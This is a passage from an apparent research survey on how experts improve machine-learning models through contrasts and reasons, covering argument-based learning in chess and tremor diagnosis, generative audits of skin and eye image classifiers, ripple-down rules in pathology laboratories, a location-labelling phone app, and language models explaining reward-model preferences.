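Možina and colleagues describe three of the eight discussions in detail. The table shows what the experts said before and after they saw a counterexample.

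| Question about the critical example | First reason | Difference from the counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Why is this bishop not bad? | Pawns leave it enough room to move (new attribute). | The bad bishop has more pawns on its colour, some of them in the centre (new attribute). |
| Why is this bishop not bad? | The opponent does not block many of the pawns on its colour (new attribute). | The same difference as above (existing attribute). |
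| Why is this bishop bad? | Its own pawns block both diagonals (new attribute). | The other bishop still has enough room to move (existing attribute). |

In all three discussions, the experts' first reason was too broad, and the comparison led them to add a second condition. They clearly knew that pawns on the bishop's colour matter, since the traditional definition says so, but they did not mention it until they saw a mobile bishop that was still bad. However, three of the four new attributes in the table came from the first question, which involved no counterexample. The contrasts in these discussions did more to narrow the experts' reasons than to produce new ones.

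In the third discussion, the program had first shown a different counterexample. The experts explained that this bishop was not bad because it and the queen together threatened the opponent's king. This was a good answer, but expressing it would have required several very sophisticated attributes, so the researchers dropped it and the program offered another position. A contrast can therefore prompt an expert to name a difference that is correct but of no use to the model.

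Možina and colleagues did not test a version of the loop that stops after the expert's first reason, so their study does not show how much accuracy the counterexamples added.

### Why the rules improved

After eight critical examples, the experts had provided seven arguments and the researchers had added five attributes. The final rules were right in 95% of the 100 test positions, an improvement of 23 percentage points. That is too large to be luck, but it could have come from the experts' arguments, the new attributes, or the new constraints on the program's learning.

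Možina and colleagues partly separated these causes by giving the new attributes, but not the arguments, to three ordinary learning methods. All three improved, so the attributes helped on their own, but none did as well as ABCN2. One of the three was the rule learner that ABCN2 extends, and comparing those two gives the best evidence that the arguments also helped. However, the attributes came from the experts' explanations, and the comparison cannot show whether the experts would have suggested the same ones if asked only for a list.

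The experts said that formalising the concept by hand was difficult and slow because they had to think of everything relevant at once. They clearly preferred to discuss one position at a time. The paper concludes that the loop saves experts' time, but it reports no times for either approach. It does not count the work of programming five attributes, one of which needed a table of weights that the experts helped to design. It also does not test how much the rules would have improved if the experts had spent the same time rating more positions.

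Both experts co-authored the study and rated the test positions, so the 95% measures how well the rules reproduce the judgement of the people who helped write them. This is reasonable for a concept that has no definition apart from expert judgement, but other strong players might rate some of the bishops differently.

In his doctoral thesis, *Argumentirano strojno učenje* (Možina, 2009), Možina reports that ABCN2 did better than the ordinary rule learner in every experiment. He acknowledges that there were too few experiments for a valid statistical test, because each one took up an expert's time. He also gave ABCN2 random arguments and found that they did not make its rules less accurate. From this he concludes that arguments cannot do harm as long as they are better than random. This seems too optimistic, because random arguments do not consistently favor one conclusion, so the data can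 outweigh them, whereas an expert with a mistaken theory will repeatedly give the same wrong reason. The training data will not correct the theory either if they contain a spurious correlation that agrees with it.

### Telling tremors apart

*Elicitation of neurological knowledge with argument-based machine learning* (Groznik, Guid and colleagues, 2013) applied the loop to tremor diagnosis, to give neurologists a second opinion on whether a patient has essential tremor, parkinsonian tremor or both. The classes differ from those in the chess study because a patient with mixed tremor has both conditions, so a sign of one does not exclude the other.

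Możina describes discussions with the physician who acted as the expert. One critical example was a patient with essential tremor. The physician said that harmonics, a pattern in patients' drawings, were a clear sign of this condition. The data had no attribute for harmonics, but the researchers could calculate one from four existing attributes. As in the chess study, explaining a single case revealed a property that nobody had thought to include.

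Two other critical examples turned out to contain data errors. In one, the physician realised that the original diagnosis had overlooked some strong symptoms and changed it. In the other, the physician could not explain the diagnosis because one attribute had a wrong value. After the researchers corrected it, the program no longer had difficulty with this patient. CINCER deliberately searches for wrong labels, whereas here they emerged because a wrong label is hard to justify. An annotator who only labels cases might also have corrected the diagnosis, but would have had less reason to check the attribute values.

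Guid, Možina and colleagues (2012), in *ABML Knowledge Refinement Loop*, report that the tremor model became more consistent with the expert's knowledge as the loop went on. This consistency helps physicians who have to check the model's reasoning, but it is weaker evidence of better diagnoses. The loop requires the model to use the expert's reasons, so it would also make the model more consistent with a mistaken expert.

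The early version of the loop chose the case with the largest error, but in these applications such cases were often outliers that nobody could explain. Možina now recommends choosing typical misclassified cases, for example those at the centre of a cluster. He also found that experts often give more reasons than necessary, which produces rules that cover too few cases. For instance, when an expert explained why a student's computer program was correct, he would list many patterns of correct code, and several proved redundant. To find unnecessary reasons, Možina proposes showing the expert a similar case of the same class that lacks one of the reasons and asking whether the argument still holds. He had not yet tried this, but it would complement the counterexamples, which reveal missing conditions but not unnecessary ones.

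A more serious gap, which Možina acknowledges, is that the loop selects only cases the model gets wrong. The expert is therefore never asked about cases the model gets right for the wrong reasons, such as a growing follicle that a classifier recognises by its size. Audits with generated images can find such cases because they do not depend on wrong predictions.

### Dermatologists compare two altered images

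In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless spots that resemble it. Two came from the smartphone apps Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, and two, DeepDerm and ModelDerm, came from academic research. The fifth, SIIM-ISIC, was a smaller version of the model that won a public competition.

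For each classifier, the team trained a program to make two copies of a photograph, one that the classifier would label benign and one that it would label malignant. The training rewarded copies that looked real, received the intended score from the classifier, and let the program approximately reconstruct the original. The dermatologists compared the two copies with each other rather than with the original, so a flaw that the program added to every image, such as a slight blur, would appear in both copies and would not look like a reason for the classifier's answer.

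Two board-certified dermatologists, both co-authors with six years of experience each, reviewed the pairs independently. They did not know which classifier a pair belonged to or which copy the classifier had called malignant. They first decided which copy looked more like a melanoma, then listed the differences and noted which copy showed more of each. They described the differences in the first 100 pairs in their own words. The team then grouped these descriptions into a list, and for the remaining pairs the dermatologists could choose from the list or add to it.

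The review used 100 close-up photographs taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin, and 92 ordinary clinical photographs. Each photograph gave one pair for each of the five classifiers, or 960 pairs in total. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so each dermatologist must have spent around 24 hours on the comparisons, not counting the earlier removal of flawed images. Each of the ten image generators took between a week and a month of computing time.

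### What the dermatologists found

The darkness of the spot, which the dermatologists mentioned in more than half of the pairs, affected the output of all five classifiers. A darker spot usually made the answer "malignant" more likely, as it would for a dermatologist. The exception was ModelDerm on dermatoscope images, a type of image its developers had not trained it on. Irregular pigment networks or a blue-white veil, both recognised signs of melanoma, also affected some classifiers.

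Pinker skin around the spot made DeepDerm more likely to predict "benign" and Scanoma more likely to predict "malignant". Hair, brown spots and the texture of the surrounding skin also affected some classifiers. In clinical photographs, darker surrounding skin was associated with "malignant" predictions from all five classifiers. DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether skin colour or lighting caused this, because the generated images did not separate the two. Either would be a problem, since cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

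The pairs can also show whether a mistake was reasonable. Scanoma wrongly classified one benign spot as malignant because it was dark and had an irregular pigment network. The dermatologists on the team found it suspicious for the same reasons and would have taken a tissue sample. Scanoma made the same mistake with another benign spot, partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves. Only the second mistake suggests that the classifier should rely on different features, but plain labelling would not record this difference because both spots would be labelled "benign".

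The team used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between each dermatologist and the classifier on which copy was more suspicious. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance and negative for less than that. The dermatologists generally agreed with the classifiers, most strongly with Scanoma, but kappa was negative for ModelDerm on dermatoscope images. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, since some of the other classifiers recognised melanoma better than Scanoma did.

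The two dermatologists did not always notice the same differences, but DeGrave (2024) states in his dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, that this rarely led to conflicting conclusions about a feature. The conclusions are more reliable for common features than for rare ones. The team considered a feature typical of malignant copies if the dermatologists saw more of it in the malignant copy at least twice as often as in the benign copy. If they mentioned a feature only ten times, chance alone would produce a split of at least 7 to 3 in one direction or the other about a third of the time. This is not a concern for background colour, which they mentioned in up to 42% of the pairs for one classifier.

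The number of mentions also does not measure how strongly a feature affects the classifier. A feature that is rare in the photographs, or so subtle that people overlook it, can still change the score considerably.

It is also not always clear which features are spurious. In 2023, DeGrave and colleagues noted that brown spots on the skin around a lesion can indicate sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma, but are not in the guidelines for diagnosing it. The dissertation adds later evidence that sun damage around a lesion helps people recognise actinic keratoses, a precursor of another kind of skin cancer. An expert who rejected every feature outside the lesion might therefore remove useful information from the model.

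### When the generator changes too much

In an audit, experts can mistake an artifact of the image generator for a flaw in the classifier. Suppose melanomas in the training photographs have a ruler beside them more often than other lesions do. A generator that has learned what malignant photographs look like may add a ruler to the malignant copy even if the classifier does not use rulers. The dermatologists would report the ruler as a spurious feature, although removing it would not change the classifier's output.

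DeGrave and colleagues showed that an image generator used to explain a classifier can change features that are unlikely to affect the classifier. They trained a classifier on photographs without artificial marks, then added a red dot to every melanoma in the generator's training data. The classifier had never seen the dot and was unlikely to react to it, but the original version of their generator still changed the dot when it altered an image.

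The cause was how the generator learned to make realistic images. During training, a second network classifies images as real or generated, and the generator learns to produce images that this network classifies as real. In the original version, the second network compared each copy with real photographs that had received the same score from the classifier. All the real melanomas had a dot, so a malignant copy without one was easy to recognise as fake. DeGrave and colleagues changed the network to compare every copy with real photographs of all kinds. Lacking a dot no longer made a copy look less real, and the new generator did not change the dot.

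They conclude that every difference between the benign and malignant copies affects the classifier. The experiment doesn't quite support this, because it tested a single mark that is easy to separate from the rest of the image. Real features are often connected. If the generator can only darken a spot by also darkening the surrounding skin, both will change even if only one affects the classifier. To make the changes large enough to see, the team had also reduced the penalty for failing to reconstruct the original, from 100 to 3. This was necessary for the review, but it may have allowed more of these side effects.

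A better check is to change one feature without the generator and see how the classifier responds. DeGrave and colleagues did this for colour by using a formula to shift the tint of all 20,260 dermatoscope images. Pinker images again moved DeepDerm towards "benign" and Scanoma towards "malignant". The largest average change was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. This confirms the dermatologists' finding about colour without relying on the generator or their perception. The team could not test most of the other features this way, because no formula adds a pigment network without changing anything else. The dissertation words some claims more cautiously than the earlier paper, saying that the altered images displayed a feature rather than that the classifier used it.

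Realistic images do not solve this problem. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* reports that specialists could hardly distinguish generated images of the retina from real ones, so physicians are less likely to reject an image because of obvious flaws. But an added ruler, or any other feature that the classifier ignores, can also look real.

### A panel with engineers and social scientists

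Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, reviewed models for eight tasks with three kinds of image: photographs of the retina, photographs of the outer eye and chest X-rays. Physicians routinely perform some of these tasks, such as recognising a cataract, but not others, such as recognising a smoker from a photograph of the retina. For tasks they do not routinely perform, the physicians could not check whether the model relied on the usual signs.

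The image generator in this study has 5,952 internal settings that each change some aspect of an image. The team excluded the first 2,048, which tended to cause coarse and unrealistic changes. A program turned each of the others up and down on 1,000 images and kept the settings that often changed the model's answer in a consistent direction. This left 42 settings across the eight tasks. The panel saw each change as a five-image animation, with the change in the model's score.

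One radiologist reviewed the chest X-rays, and two ophthalmologists reviewed the eye images. Both panels also included machine-learning engineers, epidemiologists and an expert on how people use computers. The clinicians first described what changed in the image, and the social scientists then added their comments. Everyone read the notes and searched the literature before the panel met to discuss possible explanations. The table gives some of the results.

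| Task | Change that raised the model's score | The panel's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Cloudy spokes growing towards the centre of the lens | A known sign of cataract |
| High blood pressure | Narrower arteries in the retina | A known effect of high blood pressure |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker and denser eyeliner | Make-up is related to sex and age, and so is low haemoglobin |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | A different exposure | Portable machines, often used for sicker patients, give more variable images |
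| Poor control of blood sugar | Paler edges of the eyelids | Possibly a gland disease that is more common in people with diabetes |
| Poor control of blood sugar | A thinner ring around the cornea | The clinics refer the sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remain are healthier |

The eyeliner is a clear example of a spurious feature. The engineers described the change as eye make-up. A physician suggested that the model used make-up to recognise women, who more often have low haemoglobin. The same change also raised the model's estimated probability that the patient was female. The wider panel noticed that only black eyeliner changed, and the social scientists pointed out that the effect might differ for people with darker skin or make-up in other colours.

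Medical knowledge may not be enough to explain a result, as the ring around the cornea shows. The physicians expected a thicker ring to raise the score, because such rings become more common with age and blood-sugar control tends to worsen, but it lowered the score. Researchers who knew the data suggested that the screening programme had referred the sickest patients elsewhere, and the team then checked how blood sugar and eye disease varied with age in the data.

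The panel could not fully explain why a higher collarbone position lowered the score in a model that predicted whether a patient was Black. Collarbones appear higher on images from portable machines, and the panel expected more of these images for Black patients because they are admitted to the hospital at higher rates. This would have raised the score. But portable images made up 69% of the images from Black patients and 76% of those from white patients, which would fit the lower score. The panel also considered an explanation based on the curvature of the spine, but it predicted the opposite of what they saw. Experts can find a plausible explanation for many correlations, so each explanation needs to be tested separately.

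Lang and colleagues present the explanations as hypotheses, and some of the details are uncertain. For the chest X-rays, the results section links a higher score to overexposed images, while the abstract links it to underexposed ones. The team also intended to study only models that scored about 0.8 or more on how reliably they rank patients with a condition above those without it, but the models for blood sugar and smoking reached only about 0.70 and 0.71. The features that such weak models use may be poor guides to the conditions themselves.

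The selection of changes could also have hidden spurious features. The panel had time to discuss only 15 of the 42, and one expert in each field chose them, partly for clarity and partly because they looked physiologically plausible. Favoring plausible changes is sensible if the aim is to discover new signs of disease, but the implausible ones may be what an audit is meant to find. The study gives no measure of agreement, and the panel members' opinions were not independent because they read each other's notes and saw the model's scores.

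### From an audit to a better model

The chess and tremor experts changed the model during the discussion. The physicians who reviewed generated images produced a list of features, and someone still has to decide what to do with it. The journal version of the skin study, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), accordingly calls its method a framework for auditing models. An article about the study from Stanford University's research institute HAI quotes one of the researchers as saying that it "would give developers the chance to correct the problem". CFKD, by contrast, retrains the classifier on judgements of generated images.

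How easily developers can correct a problem depends on the feature. For colour, they could add randomly tinted copies of the training images with the same labels, much as CAIPI does. For the chest X-rays, Lang and colleagues suggest training separate models for portable and standard images. They also suggest asking patients to remove make-up before an eye photograph, but note that this may not work if people who later use the model want to keep theirs on. Neither study tested whether these changes make a model more accurate.

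A mistaken expert reply also does less harm in an audit than in training. If a dermatologist overlooks the pink tint in one pair of images, many other pairs will still reveal it, but in CFKD a wrong judgement becomes a wrong label in the training data. The audits therefore do not show that physicians' judgements of individual images are reliable enough to train on. Researchers continue to develop generators mainly for auditing. For example, *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* presents one that reveals which features of tissue images affect cancer classifiers.

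### What so few experts can show

A few experts are enough to discover that a problem exists. Once the two dermatologists had noticed the pink tint, the team could confirm its effect on more than 20,000 images without asking anyone else. More dermatologists might have found other features, but they would not have changed this result. In the tremor study, a single physician revealed that the data lacked an attribute for harmonics.

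The same studies cannot show how well the methods would work with other experts. The two chess players knew the method and helped write the paper, as did the dermatologists. They were probably more patient and more familiar with machine learning than most of their colleagues. An expert who gives vaguer reasons or cannot meet the engineer several times might improve a model much less.

Without a control group, we also can't tell how much of the benefit comes from the contrasts. DeGrave and colleagues tried three kinds of heatmap, which showed little more than that a classifier seemed to look at the spot, and sometimes not even that. This is plausible, because heatmaps mark regions, not properties such as darkness or size. But the researchers assessed the heatmaps on their own, without the blinded review they used for the altered images. Dermatologists might also have noticed the pink tint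 by comparing ordinary photographs with high and low scores, though it would have been harder to separate from the many other differences between two patients.

The refinement loop should get the same kind of test as written contrasts, with equal time for each group of experts. One group would see counterexamples, one would give only first reasons, and one would only label. A fourth could list useful attributes from memory. Engineers would then program the attributes without knowing which group each answer came from, and other experts would label the test cases. This would be expensive, as Možina acknowledges in the thesis, but the chess discussions took only eight critical examples, so the experts' part need not be long.

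## Systems in routine use

Specialists in pathology laboratories have been correcting a program and giving it reasons as part of their ordinary work since 1991, whereas the experts in the case studies were answering questions for a research project. In the specialists' method, called ripple-down rules, the expert compares a case that the program got wrong with a stored case. The method is a practical forerunner of discriminative feature feedback.

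### How ripple-down rules work

Laboratories often add comments to blood test results to help family doctors interpret them. From 1984, an expert system called GARVAN-ES1 wrote such comments in Sydney. Ripple Down Rules grew out of the frustration of the people who maintained the system's rules (Richards, 2009, *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*). Two of the researchers involved, Compton and Jansen, argued in 1990 that experts never explain how they reach a conclusion but instead justify it, and that the justification depends on the context in which they are asked for it. They therefore wanted a program to collect justifications one case at a time and to store each rule with the case that prompted it, known as its cornerstone case.

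A correction takes four steps:

1. The expert rejects the program's conclusion about a new case and supplies the right one.
2. The program retrieves the cornerstone case of the rule that produced the wrong conclusion, and lists the findings on which the two cases differ.
3. The expert picks one or more of these differences as the reason for the new conclusion.
4. The program makes the choice into a new rule and attaches it to the faulty rule as an exception. The old rule stays as it was.

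Suppose a laboratory records whether a patient's TSH (the hormone that stimulates the thyroid) is high, whether their thyroxine (the hormone the thyroid produces) is low, and whether they take thyroxine tablets. For patient 1, a pathologist has written rule 1, which adds the comment "underactive thyroid, consider treatment" if TSH is high. Patient 2 also has high TSH and gets the same comment, but already takes tablets. The pathologist changes patient 2's comment to "the dose may be too low".

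| Patient | TSH | Thyroxine | Tablets | Comment under rule 1 | Comment after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (cornerstone case) | High | Low | No | Consider treatment | Consider treatment |
| 2 (new case) | High | Normal | Yes | Consider treatment | Dose may be too low |
| 3 (later case) | High | Low | Yes | – | Dose may be too low |

The list of differences between patients 1 and 2 contains normal thyroxine and the tablets. It leaves out high TSH because both patients have it. The pathologist picks the tablets, and the program adds rule 2, "except if the patient takes tablets, comment: the dose may be too low". Patient 1 keeps the old comment because rule 2 doesn't apply, and patient 3 gets the right comment at once.

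If the expert had corrected the comment without giving a reason, either difference could have explained the correction. If the program had then selected normal thyroxine as the reason, patient 3 would have received a comment suggesting a treatment already under way, and untreated patients with normal thyroxine would have received a comment that their dose was too low. Rule 2 applies only where rule 1 does, so a patient on tablets whose TSH is normal gets no comment about the dose.

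The expert can also redefine a word such as "high" locally. Preston, Compton and colleagues, in *An Implementation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, give the example of a laboratory that treats TSH above 6 as high. If this leads to a wrong comment on a borderline result of 6.5, the expert adds an exception with a cut-off of 8 and leaves the definition unchanged elsewhere.

Preston and colleagues acknowledge that the check against stored cases is only partial. A new exception cannot change the conclusion for the cornerstone case, but it can make the comment wrong for another patient whose report had been correct and whose case had not prompted a rule. The expert then has to notice the mistake and add another exception.

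### Several comments on one report

The original method allows only one conclusion per case, but a blood report may need separate comments on the thyroid and on cholesterol. A later version allows several conclusions per case. A new rule can then affect many stored cases, and it has to exclude all those for which its conclusion would be wrong. Often no single difference excludes them all. For example, the new case may differ from one stored case only in its TSH and from another only in its cholesterol.

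Kang, Preston and Compton describe the solution in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*. The expert sees one stored case and picks a difference between it and the new case, which becomes a condition of the rule. The program drops every stored case that this condition excludes, then shows one of the remaining cases and asks for another difference. This repeats until no stored cases are left. According to Preston and colleagues, experts usually reach a precise enough rule after two or three cases.

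Many later systems no longer show the list of differences, which Richards reports was too long for experts to review because of the number of possible combinations. These systems still compare a new rule with the stored cases, but the expert may have chosen the reason before seeing any of them. The figures from commercial laboratories therefore cover a method in which the contrast is sometimes only a check on a reason the expert had already chosen.

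### From PEIRS to commercial laboratories

The first system in routine use was PEIRS, at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, a survey by people who developed the method, dates it to 1991–1995. A chemical pathology registrar, a doctor training in the specialty, built about 2,000 rules, about 200 of them before the system went into use. About 100 of the laboratory's roughly 500 daily reports received comments, which a pathologist checked. Programmers set up the data at the start, but Kang and colleagues stress that the expert added every rule without the programmers' help. PEIRS ended when the hospital installed a new information system that could not exchange cases with it.

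Members of the PEIRS group then helped found Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells the method to laboratories. The company's software contains no medical knowledge when a laboratory buys it. Its *Knowledge Builder User Guide* (2021) leaves the criteria to experts each client employs. Pathologists learn to write rules in a few days, sometimes starting from a small set that the company's staff prepared.

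The table shows the main figures for rules and time. The figures that are not from the survey come from *Ripple Down Rules*, a set of slides from the University of New South Wales (UNSW), where much of the research took place, and from a white paper by Beamtree (2023), which markets the software. A knowledge base is a set of rules, typically for one area of testing.

| Where | Rules | Reports | Time experts spent adding rules |
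|---|---|---|---|
| PEIRS, 1991–1995 | About 2,000 | About 100 a day with comments | – |
| Seven knowledge bases at a large private practice | 16,558 | 6,302,456 | 353 hours, or 77 seconds per rule |
| One knowledge base over eight years | 3,000 | – | About 28 hours in the first year, about 10 or less in later years |
| 185 knowledge bases in 12 laboratories, April to September 2011 | – | Over 7.5 million | – |

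All of these figures come from people who developed or sell the method. Compton holds a small number of shares in Pacific Knowledge Systems, as disclosed in the survey. However, the company's software logged what its users did, so the times are more than impressions. They are also consistent with each other. If the eight-year knowledge base took 28 hours in the first year and at most 10 in each of the next seven, its 3,000 rules took an average of at most two minutes each.

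Compton, Peters and colleagues conclude from such logs, in *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011), that experts keep adding rules for years, and that adding a rule stays quick however large or old the knowledge base is. This is the strongest result from routine use. In older expert systems, each addition took longer than the last because someone had to check how it interacted with all the other rules.

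According to the company's website and case studies, there were over 90 sites, more than 800 knowledge bases and over 28 million patient reports a year by the time of the survey. The largest knowledge base had about 16,000 rules.

### What the laboratory records measure

The 77 seconds cover only the work of adding a rule. According to the survey, this is quick because the pathologist has already found the feature that justifies the new comment and only has to select it on the screen. Reading reports and noticing mistakes takes far longer. If pathologists checked a fifth of the 6.3 million reports for ten seconds each, they would spend about 3,500 hours, ten times as long as they spent on the rules. They would have to check reports under any method, so ripple-down rules don't add this time, but it is part of the total time needed to collect the feedback.

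The error rates are harder to interpret because the slides give an "Error (?) rate" of 0.2%, with 1.3% in brackets, and define neither number. The 16,558 rules amount to 0.26% of the cases, so the smaller figure may be how often a pathologist made a correction, which would count only the errors somebody noticed. To estimate the true rate, independent pathologists would have to review a random sample of reports, including those that nobody checked at the time.

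Beamtree reports that laboratories released 85.4% of the 7.5 million reports without a manual check. Pathologists decide which patterns the program should hold back, so this figure measures how much they trusted the system, not whether the released comments were right. The remaining 14.6% came to roughly 500 reports per laboratory per day.

The survey also lists benefits outside the laboratory's own workload. In one large laboratory, errors in test requests fell by 73%, and comments improved the detection of familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited form of high cholesterol. Even if the software caused both improvements, they show the value of good rules and comments, and a laboratory might have obtained equally good ones another way.

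Records of use show that pathologists kept giving reasons for years after the researchers had left, and that it took them a few hours a year. No laboratory experiment in this field has tested whether busy specialists will do this. Pathologists may be unusually well placed, however, because they had to review many reports anyway and their findings are already numbers in a table. A reason such as "TSH is above 8" needs no new attribute, whereas the chess and tremor experts needed an engineer to program theirs. Compton and colleagues leave open whether experts in other fields would keep adding knowledge in the same way. Adoption has also depended on people who had worked with the method before, and according to the survey, such a person had a key role in every known industrial application but one.

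The records don't show whether the reasons were worth the extra time, because no laboratory ran this method side by side with a learning program trained without reasons. If the pathologists had only chosen the right comment, at ten seconds per correction instead of 77, they would have saved about 308 hours over the 16,558 corrections. An ordinary learning program could have trained on those corrections together with millions of reports that needed none, and with so many labels, reasons might have added little. But a rule works from the next report onwards, while a learning program may need many examples of a rare pattern before it changes its answer.

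### Comparisons with learning from labels

A few studies outside the laboratories compared ripple-down rules with programs that learn from labels alone. Kang and colleagues used simulated experts on three data sets, including thyroid cases from GARVAN-ES1. Whenever the growing rule set got a case wrong, the simulated expert picked differences between that case and stored ones, using a second rule set that a learning program had produced beforehand. On the chess data, the rules built this way made fewer errors than the same learning program trained on the labelled cases seen so far, until the program had about 40% of the data. After many cases, the learning program made slightly fewer errors.

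That pattern fits the theory that richer feedback helps most when examples are few, but the comparison favoured the simulated expert because its rules came from the whole data set, including the quarter that Kang and colleagues held back for testing. A simulated expert that picked differences at random did worse than the others, which still confirms that the benefit depends on knowing which difference matters.

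Richards describes a study by Pham and Hoffmann in which people wrote rules to find positive sentences about other work in scientific papers. The rules did far better than three standard learning methods trained on the same sentences. Adding the rules took a small fraction of the time needed to label the sentences, because one rule can cover many of them. This is the most direct evidence that experts can make better use of their time by giving reasons than by giving labels. But the study dates from 2004, when learning methods started with no knowledge of language, unlike current models.

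Researchers at IBM compared ripple-down rules with a decision tree, a statistical model and a commercial tool for cleaning up Indian street addresses. According to the survey, all four did about equally well on addresses from the area that supplied the training data, but the ripple-down rules did much better on addresses from the whole of India. The survey attributes this to the rules reflecting an understanding of what an address should be, while the other methods had learned statistical patterns. The IBM version also used dictionaries and began with rules that no particular case had prompted, so comparisons between cases can account for only part of the advantage.

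### A phone app that questions its users

Unlike ripple-down rules, where the expert questions the program, skeptical learning uses the program to question annotators. Earlier tests used a program to simulate the annotators' replies. *Help the machine to help you* (Bontempelli, Busso and colleagues, 2025) tested skeptical learning with students at the University of Trento, who reported where they were through an app on their own phones.

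The data collection lasted four weeks. In the first three, the app asked every 30 minutes for the student's location, such as "main home", "my faculty" or "public transport". A separate model for each student learned to predict these answers from phone data such as movement, nearby networks and the time of day. During the first week, it accepted every answer. In the second and third weeks, it challenged each day's suspicious answers at 7 p.m. In the last week, the students only had to mark which of the day's predictions were wrong.

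Each challenge showed students the time and the predicted location, and they answered whether that location was correct. Students who said no then reported their location again. The challenges didn't include a reason or a counterexample. Bontempelli and colleagues mention that past examples could support a challenge, a feature CINCER adds to skeptical learning, but they wanted to emphasise the user's control over the data.

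Of the 77 people who installed the app, 58 sent data and answers. The number of phones sending sensor data fell from 48 in the first week to 37 in the last. Bontempelli and colleagues chart how many times the app challenged a label each day but do not say what share of all labels it challenged. On most days, more than half the challenges went unanswered, because the phone was offline or the student did not reply in time.

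When students did answer, they accepted the predicted location in 25% of cases, repeated their original answer in 60% (80% of the remainder) and gave a third location in 15%. They therefore changed 40% of the labels they reconsidered, although Bontempelli and colleagues count only the accepted predictions as revisions.

It is unclear how many of these changes were improvements. Some students may have accepted a suggestion because they no longer remembered where they had been that morning, and the third locations could be corrections or lapses of memory. Bontempelli and colleagues also suggest that people annoyed by being contradicted may have rejected the model's label whether or not it was correct. The study's design mentions GPS coordinates as a possible independent check for the university and the student's main home, but the results do not include this check.

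The challenges did not improve the model, whose F1 score was practically the same as that of a version that never challenged students. This comparison used the students' own labels as the correct answers, so it measured how well each version predicted what students would report and did not directly measure whether the reports became more accurate. In the final week, students let an average of 76% of the predictions stand, but they may have left some mistakes unmarked to avoid going through a list of about 30.

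Bontempelli and colleagues still think the data could be better, especially in longer studies with more questions, where people are more likely to become careless. Their participants were mostly consistent, so there were few errors to find. The low response rate and gaps in the phone data further limited the benefit.

The result is only weak evidence about contrasts, because the students never saw one. It does show that challenging people's answers without a contrast can give them more work without measurably improving a model. A counterexample might have made the challenges more persuasive, but it would have been harder to design than in a pathology laboratory. A student could recognise an earlier afternoon at the faculty, but a list of differences would include items such as the number of Bluetooth devices nearby and their average signal strength. Few people could judge whether those differences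 matter, as a pathologist can with a difference in TSH.

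## Tests in which language models replace the explainer or the annotator

Checking a model's answers takes people a lot of time, so researchers increasingly give parts of the work to language models. A language model can write the contrast, explain it, judge it or replace a participant in a user study. Much of this research concerns reward models, the scoring models that developers train on people's choices between two answers.

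### What a choice between two answers leaves out

An annotator's choice of answer P over answer Q is already a contrast, but it doesn't record which difference between the answers led to the choice. Suppose P is correct, long and laid out as a list, while Q is wrong, short and written in paragraphs. Training makes the reward model score P above Q, which it can do by giving weight to correctness, length, lists or any mixture of them.

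Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found that reward models do pick up such features. In 2,500 of the pairs used for training, when only one answer had a list, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. The team then created pairs that differed mainly in one feature: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On these pairs, the features had an average correlation of 0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

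One remedy is to infer annotators' reasons from many of their choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a language model reads ten comparisons at a time, along with the annotators' choices, and proposes ten differences that could explain those choices. A regression then gives each difference a weight. But a regression cannot separate the effects of two differences that nearly always occur together, such as length and detail, so someone has to change one while keeping the other the same.

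### Changing one attribute at a time

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, explain why a reward model scores one answer above another using a fixed list of 15 attributes, including helpfulness, harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in both answers, then rewrites the higher-scoring answer to make it worse on that attribute and the lower-scoring one to make it better. If a rewrite reverses which answer scores higher, the attribute mattered to the comparison.

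The method could reverse the result both by worsening the preferred answer and by improving the other in 69% of comparisons from one set of short conversations and 80% from another. In a set with much longer answers, it could do so in only 33% of comparisons. Two simpler rewriting methods succeeded in at most 26% of comparisons in any set.

In one comparison, about the owner of a phone number, two reward models both gave the higher score to an answer that kept the owner's details private. Rewriting that answer to be less sensitive or less informative reversed the result for both. For one model, making the answer less appropriate, relevant or assertive also reversed it. Jiang and colleagues conclude that this model responded to manner and helpfulness and had not recognised the privacy problem. If so, its original choice was correct but not because of privacy, and the choice alone could not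 have shown this. They suggest that a person or a language model could label the rewritten comparisons for use in training, but leave this to later work.

### RewardExplainer

A fixed list can miss whatever its authors did not think of. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, instead train a language model, the explainer, to name reasons in its own words. The method works as follows:

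1. GPT-4o writes reasons for 4,825 pairs of answers that the reward model has scored, and the explainer learns to imitate them.
2. For 4,000 pairs, the explainer proposes several reasons why one answer scored higher than the other.
3. Another language model adds the behaviour named in each reason to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
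4. The reward model scores the edited answers.
5. The explainer trains on the outcome, so that it becomes more likely to give reasons like those that passed and less likely to give reasons like those that failed.

A reason $m$ passes both tests if

$$r(y^L_{+m}) > r(y^L) \quad \text{and} \quad r(y^H_{-m}) < r(y^H),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $y^L$ and $y^H$ are the lower- and higher-scoring answers, and $+m$ and $-m$ mark the edited versions. For example, a user asks what colour red and blue make. A tidy answer with numbered points scores −0.66 and a chatty one −1.80. The explainer suggests that the first has a cleaner, more organised format. Tidying the chatty answer raises its score to −0.70, and making the tidy one less organised lowers its score to −2.52, so the reason passes.

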